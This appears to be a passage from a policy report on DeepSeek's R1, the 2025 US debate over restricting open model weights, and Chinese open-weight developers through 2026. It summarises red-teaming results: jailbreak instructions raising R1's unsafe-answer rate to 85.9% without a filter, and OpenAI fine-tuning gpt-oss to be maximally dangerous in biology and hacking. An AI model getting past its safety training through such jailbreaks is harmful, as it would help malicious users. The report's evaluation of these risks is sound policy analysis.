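*DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reported that R1 beat o1 on 5 of the 11 measures available for both models. Several of the gaps are tiny, and the one on AIME is about a fifth of a question. DeepSeek had trouble getting access to o1 from mainland China, so it took o1's results from official reports, and the two models were not tested under identical conditions.

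A fairer check is AIME 2025, a competition held after DeepSeek had trained R1. R1 solved 75% of the problems and o1 80%. Judging by these results, R1 was roughly level with o1 in mathematics and contest programming, and behind it in science and factual knowledge. Newer models have long since overtaken both, so the scores are mainly useful as a record of the gap in January 2025.

### What the $5.6 million covers

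The training cost that circulated with R1, about $5.6 million, was actually for V3. DeepSeek calculated it by counting the hours its H800 chips had worked and assuming a rent of $2 an hour for each chip. It later published a figure for R1 on the same basis:

| Work | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: main training run | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
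| V3: fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| **V3 total** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating R1's fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 total** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The V3 training hours are plausible because the main run would take about 54 days on the 2,048 chips DeepSeek used. Both models together cost about $5.9 million, still well below the tens of millions that rival models reportedly cost, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*.

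But these are the costs of final training runs. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that its figure excludes earlier research and experiments with architectures, algorithms and data. Pricing the chips at a notional rent also leaves out salaries and what DeepSeek paid to buy and house the chips. The R1 figure omits preparatory work on a smaller model, which DeepSeek did on a different chip, the A100. The V3 figure apparently also omits the training of a model used to improve V3. DeepSeek distilled an early R1-series model into the finished version of V3, and the 5,000 hours listed for that stage are far too few to have included training the R1-series model. So $5.6 million is a reasonable estimate of what repeating V3's training would have cost someone who already knew exactly what to do, but a poor estimate of what a new competitor would have to spend.

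The $294,000 figure may matter more to policymakers. Turning V3-Base into a rival to o1 took only about 5% as many chip-hours as training V3. Even with V3's training included, R1 was far below the thresholds in California's SB 1047 and the Biden administration's controls on model weights, yet it matched one of the best closed models of the day on several difficult tests.

### The licence and the missing filter

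DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which lets people use, change, sell and redistribute the material as long as they keep the copyright notice. V3's original licence was stricter and limited redistribution and large-scale commercial use (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025, *Beyond DeepSeek*). In its release announcement, DeepSeek (2025) also allowed customers to train other models on R1's outputs. The distilled models came with the licences of the Qwen or Llama models they were based on. By September 2025, R1 had 10.9 million downloads on Hugging Face, more than any other open-weight model there.

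Those downloads did not include all of DeepSeek's safeguards. On its own service, DeepSeek checks conversations for suspicious keywords and sends the ones it flags to V3 for review. It tested R1 with and without this filter on 1,120 questions about subjects such as crime, discrimination and self-harm. Without the filter, 25.2% of R1's answers were unsafe, compared with 8.5% with it. DeepSeek then added "jailbreak" instructions, which are designed to bypass a model's safety training. The unsafe share rose to 85.9% without the filter but was 4.3% with it.

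DeepSeek recommends that other companies running R1 add a similar filter. The tests show how readily the downloaded model answers harmful requests, but they mostly do not measure its marginal risk. DeepSeek published the tests with the *Nature* paper, eight months after it released the weights.

### What the release established

R1 showed that a Chinese company could match a closed American reasoning model on important tests within months and then publish the weights. It came out about four months after the first public version of o1 and about five weeks after the version DeepSeek compared it with. R1 was a clear example of the holdout argument's second premise, that developers beyond the reach of US law publish comparable weights. *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up*, also from DeepLearning.AI, describes how another Chinese developer, Moonshot, trained Kimi k1.5 to reason by a similar method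 at about the same time.

The published method may have mattered as much as the weights. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all of 2025's work on reinforcement learning in language models. Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, another of the *Nature* paper's reviewers, said other laboratories' attempts to reproduce the method suggested it worked without copying OpenAI's outputs. A rule against publishing weights would not have stopped DeepSeek, or an American company, from describing the method in a paper.

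Investors and US policymakers reacted more strongly to R1's release than the evidence justified. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost more market value than any company had lost in a single day in US stock market history, and policymakers began arguing about how to respond.

R1 had not caught up with the most advanced American models. OpenAI had already announced o3, the successor to o1, in December 2024. R1 could not use tools such as search engines or calculators, and DeepSeek admitted that it was not much better than V3 at software engineering. Meinhardt and colleagues attribute R1's popularity to its being free, adaptable, fairly cheap to run and good enough for many purposes, though not the best model for all of them.

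R1 is also weak evidence that US chip controls had failed. Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips, to comply with the first controls of October 2022. The US banned its sale to China only in 2023, so a Chinese company could have bought H800s legally before then. The slower connections made DeepSeek's work harder. Its engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to move data, and they asked manufacturers for hardware that would make this unnecessary. Meinhardt and colleagues also link the Chinese preference for efficient designs to the shortage of computing power that the controls created.

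R1 shows that a company with a couple of thousand second-best chips could get close to the frontier, which limits what the controls could achieve. But a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving customers, and the cost of one successful training run is a poor guide to how many. DeepSeek also published its efficiency methods, so American companies could use them on much larger clusters.

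## The US debate over weight restrictions in 2025

On 29 January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released R1, Meta's chief executive Mark Zuckerberg told investors that the world would adopt an open-source AI standard and that it should be American. In remarks reported by Fortune (2025), he said DeepSeek's success had strengthened Meta's conviction that it was right to publish its models. The same day, Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, introduced a bill that could have made publishing such models a crime.

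R1 led some people to conclude that restricting American weights was now pointless or harmful, because Chinese companies would supply the world instead. Others concluded that it had become more urgent to keep American chips and technology out of China. These views are compatible, and by July the Trump administration had adopted parts of both.

### R1 and the chip controls

The first argument was about export controls on chips. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) suggested that the controls might be speeding up Chinese progress by pushing engineers to use scarce computing power more efficiently. But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, an essay from the same month, that R1 made the controls even more important.

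Amodei's case began with a guess that the cost of training a model to a given level of ability was falling about fourfold a year. American companies had developed their current models about a year before DeepSeek-V3, the base model for R1, and he estimated that V3's lower ability accounted for roughly another factor of two in cost. He would therefore expect V3 to be about 4 × 2 = 8 times cheaper to train. Anthropic had spent a few tens of millions of dollars training Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If it spent $40 million, for example, the expected cost of V3 would be $5 million, close to the $5.6 million that DeepSeek reported. On this view, V3's cost followed the existing trend. V3 came close to American models seven to ten months older, and the novelty was that a Chinese company had reached the expected cost first.

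Amodei thought R1 was less impressive than V3. Reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, and every company was still spending little on it, so anyone with a strong base model could make a good reasoning model cheaply. He called this a "crossover point" and expected it to end soon, as companies increased their spending on reinforcement learning to hundreds of millions or billions of dollars. He wrote that building AI smarter than almost all humans would take millions of chips and would probably happen in 2026 or 2027. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 chips of the relevant generation, some of them probably smuggled. A company can hide a purchase of that size much more easily than one of a million chips.

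The argument about cost is persuasive, though it depends on two guesses, the fourfold rate and the factor of two. His argument about DeepSeek's chips is less convincing. He took their mixed quality as a sign that the controls were working, since DeepSeek would otherwise have bought only the best. He may be right, but DeepSeek still built a competitive model with them.

A shortage of chips would lengthen the lag between closed American models and open Chinese ones. People who accept the argument in Amodei's essay therefore have more reason to think a limit on publishing weights would work than people who think the chip controls have failed. The essay itself does not discuss such limits.

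### Senator Hawley's decoupling bill

Hawley's bill, the *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025*, went much further than chip controls. It had four main prohibitions:

- **Imports.** From 180 days after enactment, nobody could import AI technology or intellectual property developed or produced in China.
- **Exports.** From the same date, nobody could export such technology to China or transfer it within China.
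- **Research.** Americans could not intentionally do AI research in China, or anywhere with a Chinese university, company or government body. They also could not send research information to one.
- **Investment.** After a year, Americans could not knowingly own part of certain Chinese organisations working on AI, or lend to them.

Senator Hawley's office summarised the last of these as a ban on investing in Chinese AI development, but the text covers only organisations that also help the Chinese military acquire civilian technology, help develop surveillance or have some part in human rights abuses.

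The import ban could have applied to people who download Chinese weights. The bill does not mention downloading or define "importation", but its definition of technology includes almost any software made for AI, so downloading R1 from a server in China would probably have counted. It is less clear whether an American who downloaded a copy already stored in the United States would have imported anything. A wilful violation would have carried the criminal penalties of the Export Control Reform Act, which allows up to 20 years in prison. Breaching the research ban would have carried separate fines of up to $1 million for an individual and $100 million for a company, plus the loss of federal contracts and grants.

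The export ban posed a bigger problem for American publishers of weights. Gupta and Reddie (2025) argued in *The Hawley Act Threatens AI Innovation* that if an American researcher posted AI code publicly and a Chinese organisation downloaded it, that would count as an export. The same reasoning applies to weights, so the ban could have stopped Meta from publishing Llama. The Biden administration's control on weights had exempted published models, but Hawley's bill did not. The Commerce Department would have had 90 days to write regulations and might have added an exemption.

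Gupta and Reddie also pointed out that the bill's definition of AI covers practically all software, including any program that uses computation to "determine outcomes". Chinese engineers have contributed code to PyTorch, the most popular toolkit for building neural networks, and American companies would have had trouble proving that their software contained no Chinese AI work. About 19% of American AI papers had a Chinese co-author. The small federal teams that would have enforced the bill were already overstretched.

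Hawley's stated aim was to secure American economic superiority by cutting China off from American ingenuity. The import ban would not have served this aim, because an American who downloads a Chinese model gives China no technology. That criminals could still get R1 is a weaker objection, since the bill's stated aim was economic. The export ban fits the aim better, but it would have closed American open-weight models to everyone in order to keep them from China.

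Gupta and Reddie predicted that Hawley's bill would not pass without major changes. The Senate referred it to the Judiciary Committee the day he introduced it, and the tracker wtfvote.us (2025) lists no action since.

### DeepSeek on government devices

Governments took narrower steps much faster. Texas banned DeepSeek from state-owned devices on 31 January 2025, and New York and Virginia did the same in February. Several federal bodies, including the Navy and NASA, told staff not to use it, and Reuters reported in March that bureaus of the Commerce Department had banned it from their devices. In February, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood introduced a bill to extend the ban to the whole federal government.

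These bans mostly addressed DeepSeek's app and website, which send what users type to servers in China. An agency that runs R1's weights on its own computers sends DeepSeek no data. People often conflated the two. Hawley's office called DeepSeek a "data-harvesting" model, and OpenAI (2025) told the White House that users of DeepSeek's freely available models gave up their privacy, because Chinese law can compel the company to hand over their data. That is a good reason to avoid the hosted service but not the downloaded weights. OpenAI also worried that Beijing could make DeepSeek manipulate its models to cause harm. That concern does apply to the weights, since the downloaded file would contain any hidden flaw.

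The device bans are easy to defend as ordinary security rules, whatever one's view on publishing weights. They did nothing to reduce misuse, because anyone outside the government could still download R1.

### What companies asked the White House for

In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on a new AI Action Plan. AI companies' replies, due in mid-March, show how they wanted the government to interpret DeepSeek's R1.

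Meta and the AI Alliance both argued against export controls on open models, although no such controls existed yet. Meta wrote that they would take the United States out of the AI race and let companies such as DeepSeek set the standard on which the world builds. The AI Alliance (2025), a coalition that Meta and IBM had launched in 2023, argued that they would make American companies less competitive without preventing rival countries from developing their own AI.

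Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* noted that Meta's submission left out Chinese military researchers' use of Llama. Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, also observed that Meta and OpenAI were using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before most people had heard of it. The companies' arguments could still be right, but their earlier lobbying is a reason not to treat their continued support for these policies as evidence about R1.

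OpenAI described R1 as a sign that the American lead was "not wide and is narrowing". It called the choice between open and closed models a false one and wanted developers in friendly countries to have ready access to American open models. OpenAI said controls on weights, "if any", should protect American intellectual property while helping American models spread faster than Chinese ones. It also suggested that data centres in allied countries might have to ban Chinese models that violate users' privacy or create security risks.

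OpenAI wanted to keep the three groups of countries from the Biden administration's export rule and to prohibit the lowest group, which included China, from accessing "democratic AI systems". That prohibition conflicts with publishing weights, because if an American company publishes a model for developers in friendly countries, people in China can download it too.

OpenAI also used a version of the holdout argument against state laws. It complained that rules like California's SB 1047 were easier to enforce against American companies than Chinese ones and could put the American companies at a disadvantage. This is a reasonable point about competition, but it would apply to almost any rule that costs American companies money, and it is little help in judging whether a particular rule would make people safer.

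Anthropic (2025) asked the government to tighten controls by blocking sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China, making it harder for countries to buy chips without review, and placing "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". It warned that a rival that stole one frontier model would gain the product of computing power that the United States had tried to deny it. That argument concerns closed weights, but it also counts against publishing a frontier model's weights, which would give the rival the same benefit.

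The debate included little evidence about misuse, and some of it came from Anthropic's submission. The company had tested DeepSeek's R1 and found that it answered most questions about biological weapons, even when the person asking was plainly malicious. Anthropic also said that R1 did not itself have abilities that mattered directly to national security. Its answers therefore could not yet help such a person much. Anthropic concluded that the government needed to be able to test any powerful model quickly, whether foreign or domestic. Such testing is useful even if Washington cannot stop a foreign release, because officials learn from it which defences they need and how soon.

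The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, called for both American leadership in open-source AI and better export controls (IFP 2025). The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a more hawkish think tank, argued that open-source models gave China a way around US export controls (FDD 2025).

### The AI Action Plan and gpt-oss

The White House plan published on 23 July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), encourages open-source and open-weight AI. It argues that start-ups can use open models without depending on one supplier, businesses and governments can keep sensitive data on their own machines, and academics can run experiments that closed models don't allow. It adds that open models could become global standards and therefore have "geostrategic value", so the United States needs leading ones "founded on American values".

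This support was somewhat unexpected because some members of the administration worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared, according to Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025). The plan let each developer decide whether to publish weights. It also called for stronger enforcement of chip controls and for government testing of frontier models, including Chinese ones. Anthropic welcomed much of it but said strict export controls were still needed.

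A year earlier, NTIA had advised the government to monitor open weights and keep the option of restricting them. The new plan instead encouraged open weights, citing innovation and influence rather than new evidence that they were safe. The plan was not a law, so the same administration or a later one could change course.

OpenAI published two open-weight language models on 5 August, its first since GPT-2 in 2019. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) describes the larger one, gpt-oss-120b, as nearly level with o4-mini, a small closed reasoning model the company had released in April. OpenAI released both open-weight models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows commercial use and modification.

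Outsiders can remove a published model's safeguards, so OpenAI did more than check that gpt-oss refused harmful requests. In what The Decoder describes as a new safety protocol, OpenAI's researchers acted as a well-equipped attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating a biological threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on exercises in which it had to break into practice systems.

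The modified model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" danger level in both fields. It was also at most slightly better at biology than existing open-weight models, the strongest of which were Chinese. OpenAI cited both results in deciding to publish.

The second comparison, with existing models, applies the marginal-risk argument, with Chinese releases helping to justify an American one. The first comparison, with OpenAI's own danger threshold, does not depend on China. If OpenAI trusted that threshold, it could have published gpt-oss even if DeepSeek had never existed. The threshold also guards against a gradual build-up of risk that comparisons with existing models can miss. The main uncertainty is whether OpenAI's attempt was the worst case, because attackers have unlimited time to work on a published file and may find better training methods than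 OpenAI had in August 2025.

### From R1 to the futility of a limit

The release of R1 in January 2025 showed that a Chinese company could publish a model comparable to a good American one. A US limit on publishing weights would have applied to later models, so whether it was futile depended on whether Chinese companies kept up. One release could not show whether they would, and Amodei had given a plausible reason to expect them to fall behind.

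Amodei's forecast about the crossover point did badly over the rest of 2025. Many companies could still make good reasoning models nearly a year after he wrote that this would rapidly cease to be true. By December, more than a dozen Chinese organisations were releasing powerful open models, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. On Chatbot Arena, where users vote on which model gave the better answer, 22 releases from five Chinese developers ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open model there. The ranking somewhat exaggerates the gap, since only three of those 22 beat gpt-oss-120b on an index that combines ten tests. People who inferred from R1 that Chinese developers would stay competitive were right, although R1 alone was only modest evidence for this.

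R1 was good evidence that businesses could switch to Chinese weights, but weaker evidence that attackers could. The case for restricting the publication of weights concerns models that could substantially help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, and according to Anthropic, R1 was not such a model. When an American company first develops one, the case for restricting its weights will depend on whether a Chinese company has already published a model with the same dangerous ability and, if not, how long that will take.

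In 2025 the leading American companies were already keeping their best models closed for their own reasons. OpenAI published the weights of a model weaker than o3 but not those of o3. A limit that applied only to the most dangerous models would therefore have changed little that year, which weakens both the claim that it would have been ruinous and the claim that it was urgently needed.

The economic argument looked stronger after R1, but the evidence from 2025 complicates it. Meta had warned that export controls would let Chinese companies take the lead. No such controls applied to published weights, and Chinese companies gained ground anyway. In September 2025 Alibaba's Qwen overtook Llama as the most downloaded family of language models on Hugging Face. Over the year to August, Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads there and American developers for 15.8%. A ban would very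 likely have weakened the American position further. But the freedom to publish was not enough to keep American companies ahead, because they also had to build good models and choose to release them.

Finally, R1's release did not prove that China would keep allowing such releases. OpenAI's submission described DeepSeek's models as freely available and also called the company "state-controlled." If that was accurate, the Chinese government could stop further releases at any time.

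## How many Chinese developers release frontier-class weights, and how independent they are

By December 2026, at least three Chinese companies besides DeepSeek had published weights for models close to the American frontier. Each decides for itself what to release, but they share methods, investors, chip suppliers and a government, so the supply of weights is less secure than it would be if the companies were fully independent.

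### Counting the developers

Estimates of how many Chinese developers matter vary. Meinhardt and colleagues counted more than a dozen organisations publishing powerful models in late 2025. *Red Lines*, Remler's 2026 paper for the Center for a New American Security, named seven leading developers: Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, which now calls itself Z.ai. Neither source used a fixed distance from the frontier to decide which developers to include.

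A stricter rule counts a developer only if, in December 2026, anyone can download the weights of one of its general-purpose models and that model is at least roughly as capable as Claude Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 is a closed Anthropic model that was one step below the best American models in July 2026. A fixed standard is better than a threshold score on an index because the indexes change. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 60 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, level with Moonshot's Kimi K3. In October the improved Kimi K3.1 Pro scored only 55, yet Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, called this the closest any open-weight model had come to the frontier, so the scale had evidently changed. A fixed standard also suits the question of misuse, since what someone can do with a model depends on its abilities, not its rank. Remler similarly argues for judging Chinese models by what they can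 do instead of how far behind they are.

Three developers clearly pass. All the dates in the table are in 2026.

| Developer | Model | Weights published | Size | Main licence condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, a start-up with large corporate backers | Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro | 27 July and early November | 2.8 trillion weights, about 104 billion active | For K3, hosting companies with revenue above $20 million a year need a separate agreement |
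| Alibaba, an internet and cloud company | Qwen3.8-Max (text-only version) | August | 2.4 trillion weights, 95 billion active | Hosting companies with revenue above $50 million a year need a separate licence |
| Z.ai, a start-up | GLM-5.3 | 28 August | Smaller than K3 (the original GLM-5 had 744 billion weights) | Hosting companies with turnover above $10 billion a year need a security review |

The evidence is strongest for Moonshot. Independent evaluators ranked its K3 model above Opus 4.8 on several combined measures, according to AKE Group's *China* (2026), a risk consultancy's note. GLM-5.3 qualifies as frontier-class because it tied with K3. The case for Alibaba rests on tests it ran itself, whose results its model team, Qwen, published with the weights. Qwen3.8-Max beat Opus 4.8 on about two-thirds of the 31 measures, but Alibaba wrote several of those tests.

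The rule is lenient in one respect, because the American frontier has advanced since July. If a model had to score within a few points of the best closed model on the October index, only K3.1 Pro would certainly qualify. It scored three points below the leader, Claude Opus 5.5.

DeepSeek is the most likely fourth developer. Its V4 models are open, but in August they ranked below K3 and GLM-5.3, which tied for first among open models. DeepSeek competes more on price. Fortune (2026) reported in July that a million tokens of output cost $0.87 from DeepSeek V4, $4.40 from Z.ai's GLM-5.2, $15 from K3 and $50 from Anthropic's Fable. With prices that far below its rivals', DeepSeek may well be the most important supplier to ordinary businesses without being at the frontier.

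MiniMax, a Shanghai company, is another candidate. In August, the state-run Global Times reported that the company had announced a new model and planned to publish the weights (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models, lowering costs for global developers*). Tencent launched a new model, Hy4, in November. Baidu's chief executive was a leading Chinese advocate of closed models until the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. All three companies have the staff and money to keep competing, but the case for counting them as frontier publishers in December 2026 is weaker.

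ByteDance, which owns TikTok and makes the Doubao chatbot, doesn't clearly meet the rule. Meinhardt and colleagues included it among the large companies working on open models. Remler wrote that all the models Chinese companies launched around the 2026 Lunar New Year, including ByteDance's, came with open weights, but left ByteDance off the list of seven. ByteDance could probably meet the rule quickly if it chose to, as could other large companies that currently keep their best work closed. Counting only current publishers therefore understates how many companies could replace one that stopped.

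In another way, the count is too high, because a company can weaken a strong general model's most dangerous abilities before publishing it. Moonshot said it had cut hacking data before releasing K3.1 Pro's weights (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*). The three publishers of frontier-class coding models may therefore not all publish frontier-class hacking models. How well this works, and whether outsiders can cheaply train the abilities back in, are separate questions.

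### What the companies get from publishing

The launch of K3 shows most clearly why Moonshot publishes its models. Moonshot unveiled K3 on 16 July and at first offered it only through its own services. Within days it ran out of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscriptions, as Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reported. Capacity had also been short after the release of an earlier model, K2.5, when some business customers offered to commit tens of millions of dollars or pay in advance for priority, according to CnTechPost's *Kimi maker Moonshot's annual recurring revenue tops $100 million after K2.5 launch* (2026).

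Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, which let other companies serve the customers that it could not. Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at Brookings, told Scientific American that publishing gives access to computing capacity that other people have paid for and built. More than ten outside companies were soon offering K3, according to the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's article *Kimi向微软、亚马逊、谷歌要30%分成，开源模型开始"海外收租"了*. Some only pass requests to another supplier, but many, including the American companies Together AI and DigitalOcean, run the model on their own chips, so Moonshot does not pay for the computing.

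The obvious drawback is that Moonshot doesn't get paid either, unless it can charge the hosts. Its licence is designed to let it do that. The text in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3* repository gives anyone broad permission to use, modify and sell the model, with this exception:

- The condition applies to a company that gives outsiders access to a language model and lets them control its inputs, settings or training data. Moonshot calls this "Model as a Service".
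- If the company and its affiliates together have revenue above $20 million in any 12 consecutive months, it needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially.
- The condition doesn't cover companies that use K3 internally, or products in which the model only powers particular features.

The $20 million threshold applies to a company's total revenue, not just its revenue from K3, so Microsoft would need an agreement before selling any access to K3. Interconnected, a technology newsletter, called the threshold "comically low" because almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

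Moonshot's licence for K2 a year earlier had only required very large users to display the model's name. By August 2026 the company was asking Microsoft, Amazon and Google for up to 30% of their revenue from K3 services, according to the Reuters report *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Google, Amazon over Kimi K3 revenue*, published in The Jerusalem Post. The talks were at an early stage, and the companies still disagreed about how to audit usage and what data to share. At K3's launch price of $15 per million output tokens, a 30% share would earn Moonshot $4.50 per million without running the model itself. Moonshot has signed similar deals with smaller hosts.

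This business is workable partly because K3 is so large. Few customers will run 2.8 trillion weights themselves, so most have to use a host, and hosts are identifiable companies that care about licences. A criminal with enough hardware can still ignore the licence.

Alibaba, by contrast, is a huge cloud company with plenty of its own infrastructure. Early in 2026 it released the strongest version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API, but kept smaller Qwen models open. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, thinks the most likely reason for the API-only release was commercial, since Alibaba could serve the demand and customers who came for the model might buy other cloud services.

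In August, Alibaba published the weights of its top model, Qwen3.8-Max. Webster describes this as a return to releasing Max models, but Alibaba says it had never opened a model of that class, even before it turned to closed releases. The downloadable version handles only text, and users cannot switch off its step-by-step reasoning. The hosted version also accepts images and has built-in tools.

Alibaba followed Moonshot in asking large hosts for money. TechNode's *Alibaba Reportedly Plans Revenue-Sharing Terms for Next Qwen Model* (2026) reported the plan shortly before the Max model's release. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that the final licence requires a separate agreement above $50 million in annual revenue, both for hosts and for companies selling an "AI work assistant". A much smaller model, with 27 billion weights,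 has the permissive Apache licence and can run on consumer hardware.

Z.ai similarly released its small *GLM-5.3-Flash* under the MIT licence and GLM-5.3 under its own licence. Z.ai's condition is milder than Moonshot's or Alibaba's, according to 凤凰网's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026), a Chinese news report. Only organisations with turnover above $10 billion that want to offer the model to outsiders must pass a security review.

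Chinese licences were getting more permissive in 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues noted that Alibaba and DeepSeek had both dropped terms that limited use to research or restricted large commercial use, and they thought competition was pushing others to do the same. In 2026 the licences for the largest models became more restrictive again. This doesn't affect the misuse part of the holdout argument, but it slightly weakens the economic part, because an American cloud company that switches to Chinese weights may have to pay for them and negotiate with a company that Washington dislikes.

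These terms also show how a company might stop publishing without any order from Beijing. Moonshot publishes because it is short of chips and wants its models to be widely used. It would have more reason to keep its next model closed if it acquired enough computing capacity or if hosts refused to pay. Alibaba has already chosen once to keep a model closed.

### Shared methods, owners and chips

The Chinese models are technically related. All three qualifying developers use mixture-of-experts designs. K3 activates about 3.7% of its weights for each token and Qwen3.8-Max about 4%, compared with 5.5% for DeepSeek-V3. Qwen's model has 512 experts in a layer and uses ten of them plus one shared expert, which is the arrangement DeepSeek popularised but with more and smaller experts. The Hugging Face page for GLM-5.3 carries the tag "glm_moe_dsa", in which "dsa" probably stands for DeepSeek Sparse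 Attention, a method that reduces the computation needed to process long texts.

They are not copies of one another, though. Attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, takes a lot of computation when a text is long. Qwen uses a substitute that needs less computation, called Gated DeltaNet, in three of every four layers and a fuller form of attention in the fourth. K3 uses Moonshot's own Kimi Delta Attention, along with other new components that NVIDIA lists in its description of the model.

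Sharing methods makes the companies' progress less independent. If DeepSeek stopped publishing papers, Z.ai and Moonshot might improve more slowly. But anyone can use the methods already published, and DeepSeek has no say in what Moonshot releases, even though Moonshot borrowed its design. If anything, shared methods make the supply of weights more robust, since a new developer can catch up faster when an old one leaves.

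Ownership is a more direct connection. Alibaba and Tencent are both investors in Moonshot, which gives Alibaba an interest in two of the three developers that meet the rule. Trend Hunter's *Moonshot AI Raises $2B for Its Kimi K2.6 Product* (2026) reports that an investment arm of Meituan, a delivery company, led Moonshot's $2 billion funding round in May, and that the state-owned operator China Mobile took part. Meituan also publishes open models, and its LongCat-Flash-Chat was among the highest-ranked in December 2025.

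An investor could press Moonshot to keep a model closed, perhaps to protect the investor's own sales. There is some evidence that Alibaba hasn't done so. While Alibaba kept its strongest Qwen 3.6 model closed, Moonshot went on publishing, and in July it released a model that competed directly with Alibaba's. Alibaba would have been unlikely to allow this if it controlled Moonshot's release policy. The companies do influence each other as competitors, as the spread of revenue-sharing terms shows. Competition pushed Baidu towards openness in 2025, but it could push several companies away from openness if one of them found that closed models earned more.

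All the developers depend on the same few sources of chips. US export controls keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. Huawei's Ascend chips are the main domestic alternative, and AKE Group puts them at roughly 60% of the performance of Nvidia's H100 when running a model. Huawei announced support for K3.1 Pro on its latest systems when the weights came out, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Z.ai built GLM-5 to work with Huawei chips, and DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 on them. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, but in November Oracle reportedly cancelled a $7 billion lease of AI chips to Tencent under American pressure.

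A tighter chip supply would delay the next models from every Chinese developer, so having many developers would not protect against the delay. The effect on openness is less obvious, and it is risky to assume that chip controls simply reduce the supply of Chinese weights. Moonshot publishes its weights partly because chips are scarce, so under tighter controls new models might arrive later but still be open. With plentiful chips, developers might build better models but publish fewer weights.

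### Distillation and the dependence on American models

American officials doubt Chinese developers' independence for a different reason, saying that they depend on distillation from American models. Remler describes distillation as one way the Chinese Communist Party seeks an advantage, because it can reproduce much of what a better American model does at a fraction of the cost.

In the most prominent accusation, US officials said that Moonshot had stolen from Fable, then Anthropic's most sophisticated model, to help create K3. They also said that Moonshot had acquired Nvidia chips illegally. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might put the company on a trade blacklist. The Reuters report on these accusations doesn't describe the evidence for them.

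Moonshot denied that distillation explained K3's performance, telling China's National Business Daily that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. K3 does have new architectural components, which anyone can inspect in the published files. But this doesn't rule out distillation, because a company can design a better architecture and still train it partly on the outputs of someone else's model. The published weights don't reveal where the training data came from.

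The accusation is unlikely to be true if it means that Moonshot trained K3 from scratch on Fable 5's answers. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, and Moonshot unveiled K3 about five weeks later, on 16 July, which is too little time to train a model of 2.8 trillion weights from scratch. It could be enough time to use Fable's answers in the last stages of training, where a modest amount of good data can improve a model a lot, as DeepSeek's small distilled versions of R1 showed. So distillation from Fable could have improved K3, but it can't account for most of K3's knowledge. Outputs from older American models could have entered the training data earlier, either deliberately or through ordinary web pages.

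K3.1 Pro is some evidence that Moonshot AI can improve a model without a better one to copy. Moonshot says in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* that it made the model by giving K3 much more reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task. The model scored slightly above Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra on the October index. Copying can explain how a company gets close to its rivals much more easily than how it passes some of them. But the two methods combine well, so a company might distil first and then improve the result with reinforcement learning.

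Distillation happens in America too. Thinking Machines, an American start-up, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to generate some of the early training data for its own open-weight model, Inkling, which it released in July. Kimi's weights are open, so Thinking Machines could run it on its own computers. The American complaint is about distilling closed models whose owners forbid it.

The holdout argument depends on whether American companies could cut off Chinese developers' supply of answers from American models. If every Chinese developer needed a steady flow of answers from the best of these models to keep up, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could slow all of them by blocking suspicious accounts or by offering their newest models only to customers they had checked. A US policy aimed at access to closed models might then do more to keep capable weights off the internet than any rule about publishing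 American weights.

If one Chinese company gets past a block on distilling American models and publishes the resulting model, the others can distil from that one. The block would therefore have to keep working against every developer. It would probably still cause some delay, since the first company has to collect the data, train on it and release the weights before the rest can benefit. Dependence on American outputs therefore suggests that a block would lengthen the Chinese developers' lag, but it seems a rather weak reason to expect the releases to end.

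### One government

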